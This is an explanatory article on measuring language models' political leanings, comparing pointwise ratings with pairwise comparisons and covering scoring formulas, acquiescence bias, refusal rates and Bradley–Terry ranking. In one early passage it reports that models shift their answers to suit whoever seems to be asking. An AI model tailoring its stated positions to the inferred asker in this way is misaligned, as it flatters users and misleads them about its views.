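# Measuring Political Ideology in Language Models: Pointwise Ratings and Pairwise Comparisons

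## What does it mean to measure a language model's politics by rating or by comparison?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Researchers have tried for several years to measure these models' political leanings, mostly with questionnaires written for people, and have usually found that chatbots lean left of centre. These leanings matter because people use models to summarise news and answer questions about policy. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a consistent slant could shape what users see as reasonable or extreme.

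Researchers can ask the questions in two formats. In a pointwise rating, the model rates one item at a time on a fixed scale, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a pairwise comparison, the model chooses between two items, either by preference or by which has more of some quality, such as conservatism. Researchers then build a ranking from many such choices.

### How a model answers a political question

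A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asked about a tax rise, a model might put 60% on "agree", 25% on "strongly agree" and 15% on "disagree". If the software draws at random from those probabilities, the answer will vary between runs even though the model hasn't changed. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, which is why Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, had each of their 22 models score every item five times.

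The wording of the prompt is a separate source of variation. Debevc and colleagues gave eight small and mid-sized open models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with an economic and a social axis, in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer format and order of options. They read the probabilities of the four answers directly, so they could split the variance of a score *C* over prompts *s* into two parts:

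Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the randomness of the answer to a fixed prompt, and the second is how much the average answer changes when the prompt changes. Running one prompt a thousand times averages out the randomness but doesn't reduce the prompt's influence. Models also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, which is known as sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) recommends that researchers vary the asker's apparent identity and report how much the result changes.

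A researcher can ask a model to rate one proposal: "The government should raise the minimum wage. Answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree)." Or the researcher can ask it to choose between two: "Which do you prefer: (A) the government raises the minimum wage, or (B) the government cuts taxes on small firms?" A reply of 4 shows mild agreement. A reply of A shows only that the model prefers the wage rise to the tax cut, and it might have endorsed both or rejected both. If the researcher rules out "neither", "equal" and "it depends" as answers, the comparison becomes a forced choice.

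### Whose politics, and who is judging?

Both prompts above ask a model for its own position. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues did this with 89 political statements, each in 30 versions, and collected 88,110 answers from eleven models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. Such work measures an expressed position, meaning the stance that a model's answers show under a given procedure, and makes no claim about inner belief. The psychologist Louis Thurstone accepted the same limit for people in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928). He wrote that respondents might lie or be polite, but that a questionnaire would at least capture the attitude they wanted others to believe they had.

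Asking a model to place other people's texts, or politicians, parties and institutions, on a political scale is a different exercise because it tests political knowledge. A model can put Karl Marx to the left of Margaret Thatcher without siding with either. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes a study that gave models pairs of US federal agencies and asked which one people perceive as more liberal. Robinson and colleagues had models score 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* from 0 (left) to 100 (right). Researchers can check the accuracy of such answers against expert surveys, coded manifestos or human judgements.

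In a third line of work, people or judge models assess the slant of a model's answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 head-to-head evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 topics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge model rates a response from 1 to 5 according to where it falls between a left-wing and a right-wing sample text. The score therefore depends on the judge as well as the answer.

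Results do not necessarily carry over between these tasks. The Americans in the Polarization Research Lab's study perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as the two most slanted of twenty chatbots, using an average of four measures: partisan vocabulary, policy recommendations, sentiment towards public figures and political questionnaires. The two studies may have covered different versions of Gemini, which would explain some of the conflict. But Rozado's measures also gave different results for the same models. For base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, the questionnaires gave a result near the centre, while the other three measures showed a mild lean to the left. Rozado suspects that base models' often incoherent answers add noise to the questionnaire scores.

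The choice of format runs into the same difficulty. If comparison turns out to be the better way to get a model to place parties, that would be a finding about how to retrieve facts the model has learned. It might not apply to the model's own politics, because no record exists of its "real" view on the minimum wage, and it may have no settled view.

### Ideology and its axes

Political scientists generally use "ideology" for a set of political ideas that are connected, stable and dependent on one another, so a person's view on one issue helps predict their views on others. Faulborn and colleagues reason that no one can reliably place a model on an ideological scale if it argues for both sides. They therefore also presented each statement in a politically reversed form. One original statement praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and its reversal calls for a leader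 accountable to them, so a model that agrees with both statements reveals no position.

A single left–right scale can hide large differences in people's views. Someone who wants much higher taxes and much tighter immigration limits may average out at the centre, next to a person with moderate views on both. Faulborn and colleagues therefore separate an economic and a cultural dimension, following research on the American public. In other regions, two dimensions may be too few. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had models place parties and public figures from the Middle East and North Africa, where views on religion in the state, regional alliances and the Palestinian question do not reduce to left and right. Gara uses sixteen axes and leaves a cell blank where an axis does not apply, because a zero would wrongly record a centrist position. Pairwise comparisons have the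 same problem, since a judge asked "Which is more liberal?" must still decide which issues to consider.

### Reliability, validity, ordering and level

A measure is reliable to the extent that repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is supposed to capture. An ordering shows which items are to the left or right of others, while a level shows where an item stands relative to a fixed point, such as neutrality or the status quo. In the invented example below, experts have agreed on where five proposals belong on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and each of two measures returns the same numbers every time it is run.

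| Proposal | Agreed position | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalise the banks | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Raise the top rate of income tax | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Keep taxes and spending as they are | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Cut corporation tax | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Abolish income tax | 90 | 90 | 65 |

Both measures are perfectly reliable. Measure A gets the ordering right but the level wrong, so it scores nationalising the banks as centrist. Measure B gets the average right, at 50, but its ordering is useless.

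Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the gap between an item's ranks in the two lists. It equals 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Measure A scores 1 against the agreed positions. For measure B the rank gaps are 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1, their squares add up to 20, and ρ is 0. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with those of 184 members of parliament. Agreement fell from the left of the chamber to the right, with a mean ρ of −0.77.

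Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. On a numerical scale, disagreement is the average squared gap between scores, so alpha, unlike rank correlation, falls when scores are at the wrong level. If the experts and measure A are treated as two raters, Dₒ is 600, Dₑ is about 1,333 and α is 0.55, despite the perfect rank correlation. For measure B, α is 0.10.

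Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.67 as the minimum for acceptable agreement. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), people and three models labelled which way each Political Compass proposition leans, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.726. That is slightly above the minimum, but the 90% confidence interval began just below it, at 0.66.

High alpha is evidence only of reliability. Gara's nine models reached 0.86 to 0.87, but models learn from overlapping data and can share a mistake, so alpha could be just as high if they agreed for a bad reason. In the study's first version, an import error attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong parties, and fixing it raised the ordinal alpha only from 0.86 to 0.87. In an early pilot, having a model rescore the same cells from cited documents changed its placements more than switching models did.

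Real models show the pattern of measure A. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) asked seven production models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasized various issues in their manifestos, which human coders had already measured. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-step scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always answering "not a stated priority". Their placements tended to be too high, but ranking the parties by those placements was about as accurate as comparing them directly. The models could use the scale, since they placed 95.6% of items correctly when the prompt included the coded values. These results concern what models know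 about other actors' emphasis on issues, not whether a party is left or right, but they show that a model can order parties usefully even when it can't reliably place each one on a scale.

### The original case for each format

The argument for comparison goes back to Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone asked observers only for judgements of "more" or "less" and did not let them answer "equal". Observers sometimes contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison, and he used this inconsistency to place specimens on a scale: the more consistently an observer prefers one specimen to another, the further apart the two are. Observers don't have to agree on what seven out of ten means, but the scale has no natural zero, so the researcher must pick one. Thurstone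 later conceded in *The Measurement of Value* that the unit was "frankly subjective", but he valued the method's built-in checks of consistency.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models. The study of federal agencies used comparisons rather than ratings because they avoid the unknown scale on which a model generates numbers. It turned the wins and losses into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for that purpose. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, add that a researcher can ask each question twice with the options swapped, to check whether a model favours the first one. Dropping the numerical scale removes one source of error, but the prompt still influences the answers. In their experiments, which covered 1.2 million choices by five models, mostly on non-political matters, preferences shifted when the models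 made the choice as part of writing a news article or a Reddit post.

Ratings require fewer judgments than comparisons. Rating a hundred arguments takes a hundred judgments, while comparing every argument with every other takes 4,950; Robinson and colleagues had people judge a sample of 934 pairs instead. Ratings also have a midpoint, so they are at least meant to show how far left or right an argument is. A ranking of five far-left proposals by comparison will still place one of them as the most right-wing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a five-point agreement scale on models because the numbers allow direct comparison between experimental conditions, though it adds open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots.

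Ratings also did well in an early comparison with Thurstone's scoring method. Likert, Roslow and Murphy, in *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, gave Thurstone's questionnaires to groups of male students and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Thurstone's method instead took the median scale value of the statements a person endorsed. The 1-to-5 scores were more reliable on all ten scales and in every group, after adjustment for the number of items. Both methods scored answers to individual statements, and none of the students chose between pairs. Likert and colleagues also had to discard many moderate statements, such as one that compulsory military training "should be reduced but not eliminated". A pacifist and a militarist would both disagree with that statement, for opposite reasons, so their ratings would not show the difference between them.

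## How do ratings become a political score, and what distorts them?

The Political Compass Test still uses Likert's method of scoring each answer and adding up the scores. Its statements range from economic policy to religion and sex, according to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), and respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Scores on the economic and social axes each run from −10 to 10. The Political Compass, the website behind the test, treats left and right as essentially economic, so it puts attitudes to authority and personal freedom on the social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian.

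### From 62 answers to two coordinates

The website keeps its scoring formula private, but the formula is simple enough to recover. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers, fitted a linear model to the coordinates the site returned for 322 of them, and used it to predict the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic axis and 43 only the social axis. One statement, that a free market needs limits on multinationals' power to create monopolies, affects neither axis.

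Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, lay out the calculation step by step. They code the four answers from 0 to 3 and look up a weight for the answer the model chose. The weights reflect the direction of the statement, so agreeing with a left-wing statement and disagreeing with a right-wing one both lower the economic score. They then average each statement's weight over four runs, add up the averages on each axis, and convert the sums:

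economic score = sum / 8 + 0.38

social score = sum / 19.5 + 2.41

When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers in English, the sums are −48.75 and −165.75. These give scores of −5.71 and −6.09, well inside the left-libertarian quadrant.

Questionnaires without such weights need reverse scoring. If high scores on a scale from 1 to 5 are meant to indicate "left", the researcher replaces the answer *x* to a right-wing statement with 6 − *x*. *Framing the Narrative* recodes its items for this reason.

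The weights also determine how noisy each axis is. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per statement, compared with 0.47 on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues calculate that random answers give economic scores with a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about two points. One randomly completed questionnaire could easily come out two points left of centre, though the average of many would be close to zero. A score near zero could therefore come from moderate answers, from random ones, or from a model that always picks the first option while the researchers rotate the order.

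### Placing models among legislators, judges and voters

The makers of a quiz decide in advance how to score each answer. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided doing so by comparing 43 models with people whose politics are on record. They told the models to act as members of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions, as Supreme Court justices and rule on 1,749 cases, and as voters and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. They then used statistical methods to place respondents who often gave the same answers close together on a scale. The positions of known Democrats and Republicans show which end of the scale is left and which is right.

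The models' positions differed across the three comparisons. On bills, the models fell mostly between the two parties on the main dimension. On court cases, all of them were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. On the survey, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were to the left of the average strong Democrat.

The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills but among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE shifted in the opposite direction. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text, so the models' votes scattered. On court cases, the typical model sided with the two camps almost equally often, which could reflect either moderation or guessing.

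The survey is better evidence of a model's own expressed position because its questions are plainly about policy. The answers also stayed fairly consistent when the researchers dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter. Agreement between the two sets of answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

The base version of Mistral Nemo had to be left out of a side experiment on base models because it supported every policy when "support" came first and opposed every policy when "oppose" came first. Averaging the two orders would have made it appear perfectly centrist.

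### Acquiescence and reversed statements

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in surveys of people. Acquiescence can change practical outcomes. Bruinsma studied websites that match voters to parties and found that switching between positive and negative wording changed both users' answers and their matches.

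If every statement on a questionnaire is left-wing, a model that agrees with everything will look like a committed leftist. The usual remedy is to mix in right-wing statements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer to a statement as

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position, and *b* is the bias towards agreeing or disagreeing. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. Reversing a statement flips the effect of θ but leaves *b* alone, so the two can be separated. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of statement gives the position, measured from the midpoint. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias.

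If a model averages 4.5 out of 5 on left-wing statements and 2.5 on right-wing ones, its position is 3 + (4.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4, and its bias is (4.5 + 2.5)/2 − 3 = 0.5. The left-wing statements alone would put it at 4.5, and the right-wing ones alone, after reverse scoring, would put it at 3.5.

This cancels the bias only on average. The formula assumes that *b* is the same for every statement. If a model agrees more readily with bland statements, and the left-wing ones are blander, some of the bias stays in the score. Some also stays if there are equal numbers of left- and right-wing statements but one group carries more weight. Even when the total is right, the individual answers are still distorted, which matters when measuring the model's position on a particular issue.

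Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk. On neuroticism, people who agreed more with the ordinary statements agreed less with the reversed ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that gave higher answers to one kind of statement tended to give higher answers to the other. Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average, but even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus had noticeably different profiles depending on which statements the researchers used.

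The bias also made poor measurements look reliable. Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to its items rise and fall together. The models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires where agreeing with nearly any item counted toward the same political side, but it fell below zero on balanced questionnaires. A high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model has an ideology.

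None of these tests covered politics, and the bias was larger for risk than for personality, so its size could differ again for political statements. The 81–90% figure also describes only differences between models, so it would not reflect a leftward lean they all share. The finding therefore casts more doubt on rankings of models than on the claim that models lean left as a group.

Braun found a different bias, towards answering "no", in five models, including GPT-4o, on questions about legal texts. Turning a neutral choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question in English increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also favoured "no" when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" means agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Researchers who try to cancel one bias by changing "Do you agree?" to "Do you disagree?"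 may therefore introduce another. Reversing the content of the statement is safer.

### A measure built on reversed statements

Faulborn and colleagues did reverse the content. They also criticise the Political Compass Test, which has little documentation on how its makers developed or tested it and includes loaded wording and an item on astrology. They combined it with political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, so that they could compare the two. For each side *d*, left or right, they count how often a model agrees (*A*), disagrees (*D*) or stays neutral (*N*):

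Bias(*d*) = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*)

Total = (Bias(right) − Bias(left)) / 2

The total score runs from −1 for left to +1 for right. A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a left bias of 0.5. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right bias is −0.2 and its total score is −0.35. A model that agrees with every statement scores 1 on both sides and 0 overall, so it counts as unbiased.

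Nine of the researchers' ten ways of introducing a statement let the model answer in its own words. A second model, trained on 1,320 hand-labelled answers, sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. Its labels matched human ones well, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, but only after the researchers discarded the third of the data on which it was least confident. If the discarded answers were mostly hedged or evasive, the remaining ones would make the models look more opinionated than they are.

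No model scored clearly on the right. Base models were near zero, their instruction-tuned versions were further left, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 was well to the left, and the Political Compass statements exaggerated its lean. The two questionnaires ranked the eleven models similarly. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.6 on the cultural axis and 0.71 on the economic one. Ignoring ties, the questionnaires put about 80% and 86% of the pairs of models in the same order.

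A questionnaire's wording could affect its result. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Many people hold both views, but a model that tends to agree with any statement would give the same two answers. Someone using only one of the questionnaires would interpret the model's answer as a sign of ideology.

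The remaining introduction asked for a number from 1 to 5. This changed the scores considerably and in no consistent direction, so the rating was not just a shorter version of what the model would otherwise have written. The models are now several generations old, so their positions are less informative than the method.

### Heaping and probability-weighted ratings

Heaping is the bunching of a model's ratings on a few numbers of the scale. For example, a model that can use any number from 0 to 100 might give nearly every left-wing text a 20 or a 30 and nearly every right-wing text a 70 or an 80, which in effect reduces the scale to four points. All the texts rated 70 tie, even if a careful reader could easily rank them. A finer scale won't help if the model keeps using the same numbers.

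Some of the lost detail may survive in the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers it didn't give. A researcher who can see them can replace the top answer with a weighted average:

mean rating = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

Here *k* is a point on the scale and *p*(*k*) is its probability, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), if a model puts 0.55 on "agree" (3) and 0.45 on "disagree" (2), its top answer is 3 and its mean is 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 2.55. If a small change in wording swaps the two probabilities, the top answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", but the mean only falls from 2.55 to 2.45. Debevc and colleagues apply the same idea to the Political Compass by averaging the weights of the four answers in proportion to their probabilities.

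The mean doesn't show how spread out a model's answers are. A model that splits evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" gets 2.5, and so does one that splits evenly between "agree" and "disagree". Reporting the spread of the probabilities alongside the mean distinguishes these cases. The mean also treats the steps between answers as equal, though "agree" may be closer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree".

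Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities, but access to a proprietary model's probabilities depends on the company's interface. As of 2025, Anthropic's interface returned no token probabilities for Claude, and OpenAI's returned none for reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Without these probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and average the answers. In the example above, the average of four answers would typically miss the true mean by about 0.25, and reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 100 answers.

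Access to a model's probabilities doesn't always help either. OpenAI supplied them for GPT-3.5, and Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, in *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, recorded them while the model compared European parties in pairs. The probability of the chosen party averaged 99.97%. When the probability is that high, the weighted average is almost the same as the top answer. Di Leo and colleagues also point out that a high probability doesn't show that the answer is correct.

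### Midpoints and refusals

The Political Compass Test gives a model no way to decline to take a side. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and got one in all but one of 3,712 completed calls, some of them to GPT-3.5. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let GPT-3.5 answer in free text, and it avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time. The two studies used different statements and prompts, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that the response format produced many of the opinions.

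A midpoint on a rating scale is a poor way to let respondents decline to answer. Wachter and colleagues cite research on people in which a middle category added ambiguity. Someone may choose it because they hold a moderate view, are torn, or don't want to say. How neutral answers are counted can change a score substantially. If a model agrees with 10 left-wing statements and stays neutral on 90, Faulborn and colleagues' formula gives a left bias of 0.1. Dropping the neutral answers raises the score to 1, because it then reflects only which side the model takes and not how rarely it takes one.

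Wachter and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to estimate traits from test answers. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues, which eight experts and peers reviewed. They collected 105 answers to each statement from each of six models: GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of both that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another language model sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

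In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids a statement is

P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

θ is the model's general tendency to avoid answering. β is the level of that tendency at which it would avoid this particular statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid from models that answer. With α = 1, a model whose θ is two units above β avoids the statement about 88% of the time. The second stage uses only the answers that took a position. It estimates a separate θ for left and right and allows the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to vary from statement to statement, so it doesn't need the equal steps that a simple sum assumes.

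| Model | Share of answers avoided |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.55% |
| GPT-3.5, liberal version | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative version | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, liberal version | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, conservative version | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues, who call their work a pilot study, conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies had claimed. For GPT-3.5, the result supports a narrower conclusion, that the model seldom volunteered a position. It took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements in each pass, which is little evidence for an ideology score. The statement weights also rest on limited evidence. Each is based on 630 answers, but these came from six models in two families, and four of the models were trained to take sides, so the answers are far from equivalent to those of 630 independent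 respondents.

Newer models still avoid questions under some prompts. When Aldahoul and colleagues told models to answer "as an LLM" rather than as a voter, several declined to take positions. The researchers counted each refusal as a change of answer instead of deleting it, which kept the change visible. Publishing the refusal rate next to the political score would make refusals visible for any questionnaire.

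### One score for many issues

Averaging across issues can hide as much information as averaging across refusals. In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey data, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The researchers argue that the models appear moderate because their strong positions offset each other, as those of many moderate voters do.

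To measure this, they coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. The average variance was 0.60 for models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and the median voter had 0.79. Because each answer has only two possible values, the variance is 1 − *M*², where *M* is the respondent's average answer. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers were on one side, and 0.79 means about 73%. The variance therefore measures how lopsided the answers are, not how strong the opinions are. Someone who mildly supports half of the liberal policies would get the same variance as someone who passionately supports the same half.

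The issue-by-issue positions are more informative, and they only partly support the idea that extremes offset each other. About half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models were liberal to varying degrees on these survey questions. The few strongly conservative positions still matter, because a user who asks about policing gets the model's answer on policing, not its average across issues. Separate scores for each issue would show these positions, but each score would rest on fewer questions.

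### Rating a text sentence by sentence

Le Mens and Gallego (2023) showed in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* that averaging works well for placing other people's texts. Theirs is the leading pointwise method for that task. They give a model one tweet or sentence and ask where it stands from 0 ("extremely left") to 100 ("extremely right"), with "NA" for text that has no political content. They set the temperature to zero and ask for no explanation. They then average the numerical ratings to get the position of a manifesto, speech or politician.

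They tested it on four kinds of text, each with its own benchmark:

- For 899 tweets by members of Congress, posted after GPT-4's training data ended, they used ratings from 597 people.
- For 98 senators, represented by 100 tweets each, they used voting records.
- For 18 British party manifestos, they used sentence ratings by political scientists.
- For 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages, they used ratings by crowdworkers.

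The best models correlated with the benchmarks at above 0.90. On single tweets, the best models were as accurate as the average of about four human raters. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters.

Averaging helps partly because it reduces heaping. A model may give single tweets only a handful of different ratings, but the average of 100 ratings can fall almost anywhere on the scale. Averaging also reduces random errors. If they are independent, the average of 100 ratings has a tenth of the random error of a single rating. Averaging does not reduce an error that affects every rating in the same way, and the correlations with the benchmarks would not reveal it.

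The score also depends on how much text is rated at once. Submitting a whole manifesto in one prompt gave less accurate positions than rating its sentences separately, though for senators' tweets a single prompt did about as well. Because the average leaves out sentences marked "NA", a manifesto with ten far-left sentences and ninety non-political ones gets the same score as one that is far left throughout.

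## How do pairwise choices become a political ranking?

Researchers can average ratings directly because they are numbers, but a pairwise choice shows only which of two items won. Researchers turn thousands of these choices into positions by fitting a statistical model, which gives each item a score. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot ranks three proposals: raising the minimum wage, building more railways and cutting corporation tax. The researcher asks about each pair 100 times and puts each proposal first in half of the prompts, so a chatbot that always picks the first option would split its answers evenly between the two. Say the wage rise beats the railways 73 times and the tax cut 88 times, while the railways beat the tax cut 73 times. The wage rise then ranks first with 161 wins, followed by the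 railways with 100 and the tax cut with 39.

*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (Wu, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) orders US senators from most liberal to most conservative by asking ChatGPT about two senators at a time. Asking for the whole ranking in one prompt would take far fewer questions, but when asked for one, ChatGPT sometimes returned partial lists, changed the order between runs or refused.

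### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each item *i* a score λᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* depends on the gap between their scores:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ)))

Scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit the example above. Neighbouring proposals are 1 apart, so the higher-scoring one has a win rate of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The wage rise and the tax cut are 2 apart, which gives about 0.88. Doubling the gap squares the odds, from about 2.7 to 1 for neighbours to about 7.4 to 1 for the extremes.

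Adding 10 to every score gives 11, 10 and 9. The gaps are still 1, 1 and 2, so the model predicts the same win rates. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero point. As *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) explains, they can make the scores add up to zero or fix one item at zero. Either way, a positive score doesn't mean the chatbot supports a proposal.

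Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, describe a common way to find the scores. It uses strengths, π = exp(λ), so that *i* beats *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The software starts with a guess and repeatedly updates each strength:

new πᵢ = (wins of *i*) / Σⱼ (*m*ᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

Here *m*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* and *j* were compared. If every strength starts at 1, the first update gives the wage rise a strength of 161/(100/2 + 100/2), or 1.61, the railways 1.00 and the tax cut 0.39. After more rounds the strengths settle at about 2.7, 1 and 0.37, whose natural logarithms are 1, 0 and −1. With these strengths, the model predicts each proposal's actual number of wins.

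Counting wins would have put these proposals in the same order. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that counting wins and fitting a Bradley–Terry model performed almost identically when every pair was available, and that the model did slightly but consistently better when some pairs were missing. The model has this advantage because it accounts for the strength of the opponents. A proposal that won eight of ten comparisons against unpopular rivals may deserve a lower score than one that won six of ten against popular ones.

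The calculation gives no finite score to an item that wins every comparison. If the wage rise had won all 200 of its comparisons, raising its score would always improve the fit. Wu and colleagues used a version of the method that keeps scores finite, and other researchers add a penalty for extreme scores.

This is a bigger problem with language models than with people, because models tend to repeat their answers. Wu and colleagues prefer comparisons to a simple ranking partly because the distances between scores are meaningful. But those distances, like Thurstone's, depend on inconsistent choices. If a chatbot's choices were perfectly consistent, they would reveal only the order of the proposals, and the correction for extreme scores would determine the distances.

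### The Thurstonian model

Thurstone's approach, which is older, assumes that an item's value to the judge varies from one judgement to the next. In the version that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use for language models, each item's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

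where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability using the normal curve. The mean μ serves as the item's score, which Mazeika and colleagues call its utility. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding 10 to every mean changes nothing.

Giving each item its own variance matters more than using the normal curve, which is close in shape to the Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose two policies have means that are 1 apart and each have a variance of 0.5. The model prefers the higher one with probability Φ(1), about 84%. If one policy's variance is 3.5 instead, the denominator doubles and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), about 69%. A vaguely worded proposal that sometimes beats strong rivals and sometimes loses to weak ones can therefore have an average score and a large variance. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this difference in variance. Estimating a variance as well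 as a mean for every item takes more data.

### Uncertainty and fit

The lack of a natural zero also complicates the scores' margins of error. If a researcher fixes one senator at zero, that senator appears to have no uncertainty, and everyone else's margin depends on which senator was chosen. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, a study of US federal agencies, uses quasi-standard errors, which give every agency its own margin without a reference agency.

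Such margins can still be too narrow. The usual formulas treat each answer as new evidence, but asking a model the same question three times and getting the same answer adds little. The margins also leave out any change that a different prompt would cause.

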